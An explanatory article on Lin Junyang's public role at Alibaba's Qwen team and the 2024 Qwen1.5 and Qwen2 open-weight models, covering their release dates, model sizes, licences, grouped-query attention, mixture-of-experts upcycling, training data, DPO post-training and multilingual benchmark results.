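# Lin Junyang and the Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 Models of 2024

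## Lin Junyang's role and the two model families

The cloud division of the Chinese company Alibaba develops Qwen, a series of large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. In 2024 the Qwen team released two generations of these models for anyone to download, Qwen1.5 in February and Qwen2 in June. Lin Junyang, also known as Junyang Lin or Justin Lin, was the team's best-known public voice at the time.

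Both generations are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, whether or not the developer also publishes its data and training code. In its announcements, Alibaba prefers the term "open-source". Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and "7B" in a model's name means it has about seven billion of them. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token from a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then uses examples and preferences to teach the model to respond to requests. The team labels the post-trained versions "Chat" in Qwen1.5 and "Instruct" in Qwen2.

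Most of the models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Each generation also has one mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which passes each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. The name Qwen2-57B-A14B means that the model has 57 billion parameters in total, of which 14 billion are active. Code-switching is when a model changes language in the middle of an answer, for example from English to Chinese. Contamination is when a model's training data includes test questions, which can inflate its score.

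### Lin in 2024

According to Dina (2026), in *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*, Lin took a bachelor's degree in English literature and a master's in linguistics at Peking University, and joined DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, in 2019. His early work there included a system that wrote personalised product descriptions for the shopping site Taobao, according to the conference biography in AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin*.

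His rank in 2024 is harder to establish because his title varies with the date of the source. On 8 February 2024, three days after Qwen1.5 came out, Lin was a guest on the podcast ThursdAI. Its host, Alex, introduced him as "a dev lead in Alibaba" in *Google Gemini Ultra is here*. Lin talked about how the team had chosen the model sizes. He said the new model beat Mistral Medium, a commercial rival, on some benchmarks, but it remained to be seen how human judges would rate it. In mid-2024 the hosts of Emergent Behavior called him "Chief Evangelist Officer" of Qwen. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Lin described himself as "the core maintainer of the Qwen Team" and as an evangelist for OpenDevin, a separate open-source project.

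Press coverage from 2026 gives Lin a more senior position. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) describes him as heading the Qwen project from 2022 and reporting to Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. It also describes Zhou Chang as technical head of the large model until he left for ByteDance in 2024. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced, 2024) reported that departure and called Zhou Chang an important figure in Qwen. Zhou Chang had not yet reached his last working day when the report appeared, and its timeline of Qwen releases already ran to May. So Lin was probably one of several senior people when the 2024 models appeared, and the one outsiders dealt with.

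Some of that work was routine upkeep. In *Update README.md*, Lin, posting as JustinLin610 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, added the new 32B and MoE models to the list of sizes in a Qwen1.5 model's description.

The Qwen2 technical report does not show how much Lin contributed. It has about 60 authors, and the citation in Qwen's release post for Qwen2 lists them alphabetically by given name. "Junyang Lin" comes twenty-fourth, between Jinzheng He and Kai Dang. Zhou Jingren, who ran the whole laboratory, is three places ahead of him only because of spelling. Many machine-learning papers put the main contributor first and the supervisor last, but an alphabetical list does not show these roles. Statements in the report and the release posts therefore belong to the team, and only what Lin said or signed alone can count as his own view.

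### The sequence of releases

Qwen released Qwen1.5 on 5 February 2024, just before the Chinese New Year, according to its release log. Qwen calls it "the beta version of Qwen2" on the model pages, including the one for the 110B model. The series began with six sizes, and Qwen added more models through the spring. The first MoE model came out on 28 March and the 32B model in early April (机器之心 gives 7 April). The 110B model, the first in the series above 100 billion parameters, followed on 25 April, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The Qwen1.5 release post still has the phrase "six sizes" but lists eight, evidently because the team added the later ones after publication.

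Sources date Qwen2's release to either 6 or 7 June, and 7 June is the better date for the public launch. The team's log gives 6 June, but Alibaba (2024) wrote on Tuesday 11 June that the series had launched "on Friday", which was 7 June. A dated listing of the launch post, *Hello Qwen2* (Qwen, 2024), also gives 7 June. The log is a day earlier than the Chinese press on the MoE model too, giving 28 March where 机器之心's timeline gives 29 March. A difference in time zones would explain both gaps, as would a short delay between uploading the files and announcing them.

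The technical report came out on 15 July. A day later, the team added a note to the June post saying that the report takes precedence where the two differ on the instruct models' results.

### Why so many sizes

| Dense models | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2 | Weights at two bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | yes | yes | about 1 GB |
| 1.5B | no | yes | about 3 GB |
| 1.8B | yes | no | about 4 GB |
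| 4B | yes | no | about 8 GB |
| 7B | yes | yes | about 15 GB |
| 14B | yes | no | about 28 GB |
| 32B | yes | no | about 64 GB |
| 72B | yes | yes | about 144 GB |
| 110B | yes | no | about 220 GB |
| **MoE model** | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen2-57B-A14B | about 28 GB and 115 GB |

The last column explains most of the table. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so the memory a model needs in gigabytes is roughly twice its parameter count in billions. Qwen2-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters and needs about 15 GB, which fits on one high-end graphics card for gamers. A 72B model needs about 144 GB, more than a single 80 GB data-centre card can hold. These figures cover the weights alone; the text that the model is working on takes up memory as well. (The Qwen2 post gives 7.07 billion parameters for the 7B model in one table and 7.6 billion in another.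 The second figure agrees with the 7.61 billion that Qwen later listed for the 7B model of the next generation, Qwen2.5.)

Users often want the best model that fits their hardware, and a wide gap between model sizes leaves part of that hardware idle. Qwen made this case for its 32B model in April 2024, arguing that about 30 billion parameters was a "sweet spot" because the 14B model was too weak, especially as an agent (a program that carries out tasks with tools), and the 72B model cost too much to run. The team's own results only partly support this. On MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades conversations out of ten, the 32B chat model scored 8.30 and the 72B one 8.61, a gap the team called "relatively small". The gap was wider on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, with 27.5% for the 32B model and 36.6% for the 72B.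 The 32B base model was slightly better than the 72B one at competition mathematics but worse on general knowledge. Many users would have accepted these differences because the 32B model needed less than half the memory.

The team intended the smallest Qwen2 models, 0.5B and 1.5B, for portable devices such as phones and smart glasses. In the Qwen1.5 post, the team had already noted a surge of interest in small models and promised to work on transferring the abilities of large models to them.

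Qwen2 nevertheless dropped both the 14B and the 32B sizes, leaving its MoE model as the only one between 7B and 72B. The release post compared that model with dense models of 32 to 34 billion parameters. The comparison makes sense for speed, since only 14 billion parameters are active, but much less for memory, because all 57 billion have to be loaded. Users whose hardware could just hold Qwen1.5-32B had no Qwen2 model of similar size to upgrade to.

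Qwen2.5 came out on 19 September 2024, three months after Qwen2. It brought back the 14B and 32B sizes and added a 3B model. The team said users wanted models with 10 to 30 billion parameters for production use and 3 billion for mobile applications. It also reported that the new 14B model outperformed Qwen2-57B-A14B while using about a quarter of the memory. In April 2025, Zhou Jingren told the Chinese outlet LatePost that 32B was still the size businesses liked best. The interview appears in English in Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*.

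### Tools and licences

The Qwen team described Qwen1.5, released in February, as a small step in model quality but "a big step towards developer experience".

The main change in Qwen1.5 was that the team merged the model code into transformers, Hugging Face's widely used Python library for loading and running models, starting with version 4.37.0. Earlier Qwen models came with their own code, and users had to set an option named "trust_remote_code" to let the library download and execute it. Qwen1.5 models loaded like any others in the library. The team also replaced its own chat function with the library's standard method of formatting a conversation.

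Alongside the full models, the team published quantized versions, which store each parameter in fewer bits but lose some precision. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights of a 72B model shrink from 144 GB to about 36 GB. Outside software also supported the models. vLLM runs them on servers and can provide the same interface as OpenAI's paid service, so a programmer can switch an existing application to Qwen with few changes. llama.cpp runs them on personal computers, and Ollama does this with a single typed command. The first MoE model had less support and worked only with transformers and vLLM at launch. In the Qwen2 post in June, the team thanked nearly thirty outside projects by name, including OpenDevin.

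Weights that anyone can download still carry legal terms. For Qwen2 the team split them by size:

- Qwen2-72B and Qwen2-72B-Instruct kept the Qianwen License, Alibaba's own.
- Qwen2-0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 57B-A14B moved to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, alter and sell the software so long as they preserve its notices.

Alibaba kept its own license conditions only for the largest and most capable model, but Qwen (2024) told users on the project's GitHub page that they did not have to submit a request for commercial use. The 72B model of Qwen2.5 was also not released under Apache 2.0.

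### Why Alibaba released the weights

In the Qwen2 post, the team explained the looser licences by saying that more openness could "accelerate the applications and commercial usages of Qwen2 all around the world". Zhou Jingren linked openness to Alibaba's cloud business in June 2024, saying the company hoped "to build the most open cloud in the AI era". Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power, which firms need to run even a free model.

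In the 2025 interview, Zhou argued that models would become a basic input to production and that giving them away would spread them faster. Companies would readily try a free model in their business, and their feedback, along with the work of outside developers, would improve the technology. He thought keeping models closed was riskier, since open software tends to catch up. This is a company's account of its own strategy, but the strategy had visibly worked by 2025, when Zhou could point to more than 100,000 models that other people had built on Qwen. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026), which translates Chinese reporting, mentions concerns inside Alibaba that free weights might cut into sales of paid access.

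Accounts differ on how much of the policy was Lin's. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, calls him "key to releasing their open weight models from 2024 onwards", and AI Engineer says he championed downloadable weights, many sizes and permissive licences. However, Pandaily describes Zhou as the main decision-maker, and the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) cites insiders who credit the strategy to Zhou rather than to Lin alone. The two views are compatible if Zhou set the policy and Lin argued for it in public and saw the releases through.

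Lin left Qwen in March 2026, while Alibaba was planning to split the team by function. He thought instead that its parts should work more closely together. In August 2026 he launched Pragmatik Labs in Shanghai. China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the company is developing AI agents for the digital and physical worlds.

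## Model design and the move to mixture-of-experts

Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 are both Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models of the time. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward block that then processes each token separately. Qwen2 uses a more efficient form of attention at every size, and its mixture-of-experts (MoE) model also changes the feed-forward blocks.

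### Attention and the memory per token

For every token, an attention block computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more its token's value contributes to the result. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention keeps separate queries for each head but has several heads share one set of keys and values. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes both with one setting, the number of key-value heads. If it equals the number of query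 heads, the model uses multi-head attention, and if it is smaller but above one, grouped-query attention.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, list 80 layers for Qwen2-72B, with 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. The cache for one token is therefore:

2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB

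If all 64 heads had their own keys and values, the cache would take 2.5 MiB per token. A text of 32,768 tokens would then need 80 GiB instead of 10 GiB. The larger cache would be more than half the size of the weights, and a server needs a separate cache for each conversation it is handling.

According to Qwen, only the 32B and 110B models in Qwen1.5 used grouped-query attention. In Qwen2, six to eight query heads share each key-value head, depending on the model, which shrinks the key-value cache by the same factor.

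A language model needs a table that turns each vocabulary entry into a list of numbers, and usually a second table of the same size to score candidates for the next token. In Qwen2-0.5B, one such table has about 136 million parameters, more than a quarter of the whole model. So the team also saved memory in the two smallest Qwen2 models, 0.5B and 1.5B, by using a single table for both jobs.

### Extending the context

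The team trained Qwen2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens for most of pre-training and 32,768 in the final phase. Two techniques then extended the context length, the amount of text the model can work on at once, to 131,072 tokens, four times the longest training sequences. Dual Chunk Attention splits a long text into chunks and adjusts how the model represents the distance between tokens, both within and across chunks. If the text fits into one chunk, the result is the same as with ordinary attention. YARN rescales the attention weights to work better on long inputs.

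The two techniques together improved scores on NeedleBench, a test in which a model must answer questions by combining two to five facts hidden in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, they raised Qwen2-72B-Instruct's score from 73.05 to 90.27. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gained more, from 38.77 to 66.32, but remained far behind. The team rated the MoE model as proficient only up to 64,000 tokens, even on an easier test with single facts.

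Grouped-query attention matters most at long context lengths. At 131,072 tokens, the 72B model's key-value cache takes 40 GiB. If every attention head had separate keys and values, the cache would take 320 GiB, more than twice as much memory as the weights.

### How an MoE layer works

In an MoE layer, a gate decides which experts process a token. Yang and colleagues describe the layer with two equations:

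$$\mathbf{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(G(\mathbf{x}))$$

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \in \operatorname{top}_k(\mathbf{p})} \mathbf{p}_i E_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here **x** is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point. The gate *G* computes a score for each expert, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then selects the *k* experts with the largest weights and runs only those. It multiplies the output of each selected expert, *E*ᵢ(**x**), by that expert's weight and adds the results to get **y**.

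The gate selects experts separately for each token in each layer. Unselected experts use no computation for that token, but they have to stay in memory because the gate may select them for the next one.

Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. Each expert is as large as the whole feed-forward block of Mistral's 7B dense model. The Qwen team used fine-grained experts, which are smaller and more numerous, and ran more of them at once. Choosing two experts out of eight allows 28 combinations, while choosing eight out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion. Yang and colleagues argue that having more combinations improves performance for the same number of total and active parameters. These counts are only suggestive, since a model may never use most of the combinations. Qwen said it had settled on 64 experts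 after extensive experiments but did not publish the results for other layouts.

Qwen's MoE models also have shared experts, which run for every token. These can learn what is useful for most tokens, so the routed experts, which the gate chooses among, can specialise. The two equations cover only the routed experts; the layer adds the shared experts' output to that of the routed experts.

### Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B

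The team first tried this design at a small scale in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which it released in March 2024. Each layer has four shared experts and 60 routed experts, four of which run for each token. The team built the model from Qwen-1.8B, an earlier dense model, and compared it with Qwen1.5-7B.

| | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 14.3 billion | 7.7 billion |
| Active parameters | 2.7 billion | 7.7 billion |
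| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| Multilingual tests | 40.8 | 45.2 |
| MT-Bench (chat version) | 7.17 | 7.60 |
| Requests per second (chat version) | 2.01 | 1.15 |

The Qwen team described the MoE model as equal in performance to Qwen1.5-7B. That is fair for general knowledge and school mathematics, but the MoE model was clearly weaker in other languages and in conversation. The team acknowledged that the chat version needed work. Yang and colleagues report that in the Qwen team's own later tests, the MoE chat model averaged 44.5 in Chinese and 47.0 in English, about three points below Qwen1.5-7B-Chat in each.

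The MoE model cost 75% less to train than Qwen1.5-7B, according to Qwen, partly because it used fewer parameters per token and partly because it started from an already trained model. On a single 80 GB data-centre card, with requests of 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, it was about 1.74 times as fast, a smaller gain than the threefold difference in active parameters would suggest. Its weights also needed nearly twice as much memory.

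DeepSeekMoE 16B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also has fine-grained and shared experts and about 2.8 billion active parameters, but it scored only 45.0 on MMLU and 18.8 on GSM8K in Qwen's table. The MoE design alone therefore cannot explain the Qwen model's results, which probably owe much to its training data and the dense model it started from.

### The parameters of Qwen2-57B-A14B

The Qwen2 MoE model scaled up the same approach. The team explained why in the model's official description, which the PaddleNLP software library reproduces on its documentation page *Qwen2-57B-A14B*. A dense model of about 32 billion parameters was expensive to train, and the team still considered a 14B model too weak for complex tasks.

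The published dimensions are enough to check both parameter counts in the model's name. Each expert consists of three matrices. Two of them each map a token's representation from 3,584 numbers to 2,560, and the third maps the result back to 3,584. One expert therefore has 3 × 3,584 × 2,560 parameters, or about 27.5 million. Each of the 28 layers has 64 routed experts and 8 shared ones.

| Part of the model | Total parameters | Active for one token |
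|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (64 per layer, 8 running) | 49.3 billion | 6.2 billion |
| Shared experts (8 per layer, all running) | 6.2 billion | 6.2 billion |
| Attention and gates | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Vocabulary tables | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| **Sum** | **57.4 billion** | **about 14 billion** |

The total matches the 57.41 billion listed in Qwen's release post. The experts hold nearly all of the parameters, and the routed experts not used for a given token make up three quarters of the model. The shared experts do half of the expert computation but hold a ninth of the expert parameters.

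### Building it from Qwen2-7B

The team made this model by upcycling, which turns a trained dense model into an MoE model, rather than training it from scratch. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) describes the standard recipe, which copies the dense feed-forward block into every expert. Different tokens then go to different experts during training, and the copies gradually diverge. One experiment in the paper took a dense model trained for 14 passes through the data and trained MoE versions of it for seven more. Versions whose experts started from random values took a long time to catch up with those whose experts started as copies.

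Qwen2-57B-A14B has the same number of layers, representation size and attention heads as Qwen2-7B, but its experts are much narrower than the dense model's feed-forward blocks. A straight copy would not fit. Yang and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Copy the dense block enough times to supply all the experts. The number of copies is ⌈*n* × *h*ₑ / *h*⌉, where *n* is the number of experts, *h*ₑ is the number of intermediate units in an expert, *h* is the number in the dense block, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 64 experts of 2,560 units and a dense block of 18,944, the result is 8.65, which rounds up to nine copies.
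2. Shuffle the units within each copy. This leaves the output of the whole block unchanged, but different units will end up together when the block is cut.
3. Cut the copies into experts of 2,560 units and discard what is left over.
4. Replace half of the parameters in each expert, chosen at random, with new random values.

The team then trained the result on 4.5 trillion more tokens. Qwen2-7B had already learned from 7 trillion.

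The last step, re-initialising half of the parameters in each expert, discards some of what the dense model had learned so that the experts differ from the start. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which describes a later family of multilingual MoE models, supports this reasoning. It states that exact copies discourage experts from becoming different, and its method also re-initialises part of each expert. In March 2024, Qwen had reported, without giving figures, that randomness made its first MoE model train faster and perform better. *Sparse Upcycling*, however, found that copying some experts and starting others from scratch worked less well than copying them all. That experiment randomised whole experts, whereas the Qwen team kept half of the learned parameters in each one.

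Upcycling also reduced the compute needed to train the model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, training 14 billion active parameters on 4.5 trillion tokens took a little over a quarter of the compute needed to train a 32B dense model on 7 trillion tokens. This excludes the compute used for Qwen2-7B, which the team was producing anyway.

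### Did it match a 30B dense model?

Yang and colleagues expected Qwen2-57B-A14B to match a dense Qwen2 model of about 30 billion parameters. No such model existed, so they compared it with Qwen1.5-32B and with Yi-1.5-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Qwen2-7B appears in a separate table in their report, but it belongs beside the others because it is the model that the team started from. These are the scores of the base models:

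| | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-57B-A14B | Qwen1.5-32B | Yi-1.5-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, approximate | 15 GB | 115 GB | 64 GB | 68 GB |
| MMLU | 70.3 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 40.0 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 48.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 62.6 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| HumanEval | 51.2 | 53.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.9 | 71.9 | 64.2 | 65.5 |
| GSM8K | 79.9 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
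| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44.2 | 43.0 | 36.1 | 41.7 |

The claim holds up well against Qwen1.5-32B. The MoE model scored higher on 19 of the 21 tests in the full table. It was also faster, handling 9.40 requests per second on two data-centre cards, compared with 5.18 for Qwen1.5-32B, according to PaddleNLP's copy of the model description. But Qwen1.5-32B belonged to the previous generation, and better training data could account for much of the gain.

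Yi-1.5-34B was a stronger competitor. It beat the Qwen model on six of the seven English tests for which the report gives Yi's scores, including by more than nine points on BBH. The Qwen model was better at programming and competition mathematics. The report's claim that the Qwen model outperformed the others in coding and mathematics is slightly too strong, because Yi-1.5-34B scored higher on GSM8K.

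Qwen2-57B-A14B looks weakest when compared with Qwen2-7B. The two base models were nearly equal in mathematics, and the larger one scored less than two points higher on HumanEval. The instruct versions tied on HumanEval at 79.9, and the 7B model led on MATH, 52.9 to 49.1. The larger model's advantage over Qwen1.5-32B in code and mathematics therefore came mostly from Qwen2's training, which the 7B model shared, and only slightly from the added experts.

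The MoE model did improve on Qwen2-7B elsewhere, gaining six points on both MMLU and MBPP. Its instruct version scored 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 44.1 for the 7B instruct model. The largest gain was on MGSM, a set of school math problems in several languages, where Qwen reported 74.0 for the MoE model and 57.0 for the 7B one. The larger model needed more than seven times as much memory as Qwen2-7B and used nearly twice as many parameters per token, so whether the gains justified the hardware depended on the user.

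In the team's own Chinese tests, the MoE model scored 64.2 for knowledge, below Qwen1.5-32B-Chat's 68.6, but did better in most other areas. The team attributed only this weakness to too little pre-training. Too little training might also explain the model's weakness in mathematics, since half of each expert started from random values and had only 4.5 trillion tokens to learn from, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. They planned to continue pre-training the model to see how it improved.

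### Later MoE models

In the next generation, Qwen2.5, all seven open-weight sizes were dense. Alibaba kept the two MoE models, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, proprietary.

Open-weight MoE models returned with Qwen3 on 29 April 2025. One had 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active, and the other had 235 billion with 22 billion active. Both used about a tenth of their parameters for each token, compared with a quarter in Qwen2-57B-A14B.

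In a 2025 developer conference talk, transcribed in AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen*, Lin said that the "future trend is belonging to the MoE models", at least for that year and perhaps the following ones, and promised more of them. He also said that the smaller Qwen3 MoE model, with only 3 billion active parameters, could beat QwQ-32B, the team's dense reasoning model, on some tasks. He still recommended a 32B dense model to developers who wanted to run a model locally or train it further with reinforcement learning.

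## Training data and language coverage

Qwen2-7B has about as many parameters as Qwen1.5-7B but did far better in mathematics and programming. Yang and colleagues credit such gains to better data. They expanded the pre-training set from 3 trillion tokens to 7 trillion, with much more code, mathematics and text in languages other than English and Chinese.

The team used existing Qwen models, along with simpler rules, to filter out low-quality text. They also used the models to write new text for the training set. Experiments on small models helped the team decide how to mix sources and subjects. The team added instruction data, meaning tasks with their answers, so even the base models had some training in following instructions.

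The team added many more long texts for the longer sequences at the end of pre-training. In his show notes for ThursdAI on 6 June 2024, the host, Alex, paraphrased Lin as saying that the context length stopped at 128,000 tokens because long sequences were hard to find. This is consistent with the much shorter sequences the team trained on.

### The 12-trillion-token trial

The team also relaxed the quality filter to build a larger dataset of 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on it was not significantly better than one trained on 7 trillion. Yang and colleagues suspected that more data does not necessarily help. Given the cost, they used the 7-trillion-token set for the larger models and trained only Qwen2-0.5B on all 12 trillion.

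Training the 72B model on the larger set would have taken about 70% more compute. The 0.5B run used about 1% as much compute as the 72B run, so the extra tokens added little compute there.

The trial is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues give neither the size of the test model nor its scores. A small model may stop benefiting from more text well before a large one does. If the test model was the 0.5B one, the result is weak evidence about a 72B model. The additional 5 trillion tokens were also text that the stricter filter had rejected, so the trial could not show how a model trained on 12 trillion tokens of the better text would have performed.

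The team trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and said that the growth in data was crucial to the progress of the series. This suggests that the quality of the text, rather than its quantity, limited the 12-trillion-token trial. It is not proof, because the team changed more than the amount of data between the two generations.

The small Qwen2 models also improved a great deal, which Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to more pre-training data. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct scored 40.1 on GSM8K (school mathematics), up from 11.3 for Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, whose base model was trained on only 7 trillion tokens, improved almost as much, scoring 61.6 compared with 35.3 for the slightly larger Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from the first 7 trillion tokens.

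Dividing tokens by parameters gives a rough idea of how much training each model received for its size. Willison (2024) gives the figure of about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in a blog post, in a passage on Qwen's data.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 3 trillion | 42 |
| Qwen2-72B | 7 trillion | 97 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15 trillion | 214 |
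| Qwen2-7B | 7 trillion | 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7 trillion | 4,700 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 12 trillion | 24,000 |

Qwen2-72B was trained on less than half as many tokens per parameter as Llama-3-70B. The comparison is inexact because the two families divide text into tokens differently. The 0.5B model's very high ratio of tokens to parameters makes sense for phones, where memory limits model size, because extra training doesn't increase the memory or computation needed to run the model.

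### Post-training with little human labelling

Post-training used far less data than pre-training. The team first trained the models on more than 500,000 instructions paired with good answers, going through the set twice. It then trained them on preference data, in which each instruction has a better and a worse answer.

Yang and colleagues wanted to minimize human labelling. Software tagged a large collection of instructions by topic and type, and people corrected the tagging scheme. The team selected a varied set of instructions and had Qwen models make them harder by adding constraints. Qwen models of different sizes then answered them, and human annotators ranked the answers. The team used the best answers as examples to imitate and the rankings to create preference pairs.

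The rest of the data came from automated methods:

- For mathematics, a model wrote several solutions to each problem. The team kept those that reached the right answer by reasoning the model considered sound, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. This is called rejection sampling.
- For programming, a model wrote both solutions and test cases, and the team ran the code against the tests. A similar method worked for instructions with a checkable constraint, such as a length limit: the model wrote a small program to check whether an answer complied.
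- For creative writing, the team started with literary works in the public domain and had a model write instructions that each work could answer. For role-play, it gave a model character profiles from sources such as Wikipedia.
- For safety and values, the team compiled a list of principles and had a model write some answers that followed them and others that broke them.

These methods vary in reliability. A known answer to a mathematics problem provides a check independent of the model. Test cases are a weaker check when a model writes both the code and the tests, because it can make the same mistake in both. For the answers based on principles, the model itself had to judge whether they followed the rules.

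### Direct preference optimization

The team trained on the preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It adjusts the model directly to favour the better answer in each pair. For an instruction *x* with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

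Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before DPO. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference copy.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Only the difference between the two terms matters, so the loss can also fall when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

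The team trained Qwen2 with direct preference optimization (DPO) in two stages. The offline stage used a set of preference pairs compiled beforehand. In the online stage, the current model generated several answers to each instruction, a separate reward model scored them, and the best and worst answers formed a new pair. The online pairs therefore reflected mistakes the model was still making. Because training on preferences can weaken other abilities, the team used the Online Merging Optimizer to limit this loss.

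Qwen had already used DPO for Qwen1.5, along with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. The earlier Qwen chat models had learned only from example answers.

### The complaint about the dataset

When Qwen2 came out, outsiders knew little about its training data. AI News (2024), a newsletter that summarises online discussion of AI, titled its 6 June issue *Qwen 2 beats Llama 3 (and we don't know how)*. It complained of "zero details on dataset" and found only a few hints about post-training in the release post.

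The July report partly addressed the complaint by giving the number of tokens, the outcome of the 12-trillion-token trial and a much fuller account of post-training. It did not disclose the sources of the pre-training text, the shares of code, mathematics and each language, or how much of the text Qwen models had generated. Other developers could copy the general approach but could not rebuild the dataset or work out which change had helped most.

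In the team's internal English tests, Qwen2-72B-Instruct came out slightly behind Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues suggested that the amount of English text in pre-training was partly responsible, but nobody outside the team can check this because the team has not published each language's share of the data.

### From 12 languages to 29

The Qwen team tested the Qwen1.5 base models in 12 languages besides English and Chinese: Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. Qwen1.5-72B beat both GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B in exams, understanding, mathematics and translation. It trailed GPT-4 in everything except translation, and by a wide margin in mathematics (61.7 to 80.1). Not every test covered all 12 languages, and the mathematics questions came in only six. The team had built its first multilingual evaluation system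 for this release, and the good results persuaded it to put more effort into multilingual post-training.

With Qwen2, the team named 27 languages besides English and Chinese that it had deliberately included in training. Qwen grouped them by region:

| Region | Languages |
|---|---|
| Western Europe | German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Dutch |
| Eastern and Central Europe | Russian, Czech, Polish |
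| Middle East | Arabic, Persian, Hebrew, Turkish |
| East Asia | Japanese, Korean |
| South-East Asia | Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Lao, Burmese, Cebuano, Khmer, Tagalog |
| South Asia | Hindi, Bengali, Urdu |

The 12 languages are those in which the team tested Qwen1.5, which was probably trained on text in others too. The 27 are languages in Qwen2's training data. The team did not publish separate quality scores for most of them, so users could not tell from the release how well Qwen2 wrote Khmer or Cebuano.

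All Qwen2 models share one tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. It uses byte-level byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several. Because computers store all text as bytes, the tokenizer can represent any language. Its vocabulary has 151,646 entries, including three control tokens for purposes such as marking the end of a text.

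Yang and colleagues state that the tokenizer compresses text better than the alternatives, so the same passage takes fewer tokens and less computation to process, but they give no figures by language. They reused the tokenizer from the first Qwen generation without rebuilding it for the new data. A script that was rare in the text used to build the vocabulary will have few merged tokens. A Khmer or Burmese character takes three bytes, so it can need up to three tokens.

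### Multilingual test scores

Yang and colleagues tested the base models in the same four areas as before:

| | Qwen1.5-72B | Qwen1.5-110B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 66.4 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Understanding | 78.2 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 76.0 |
| Translation | 35.6 | 36.2 | 38.0 | 37.8 |

Qwen2-72B was well ahead of Llama-3-70B in exams and mathematics, slightly ahead in understanding, and about equal in translation. The pattern was similar for the small models. Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 57.5 to 36.3 in mathematics but was slightly behind in translation, 31.5 to 31.9.

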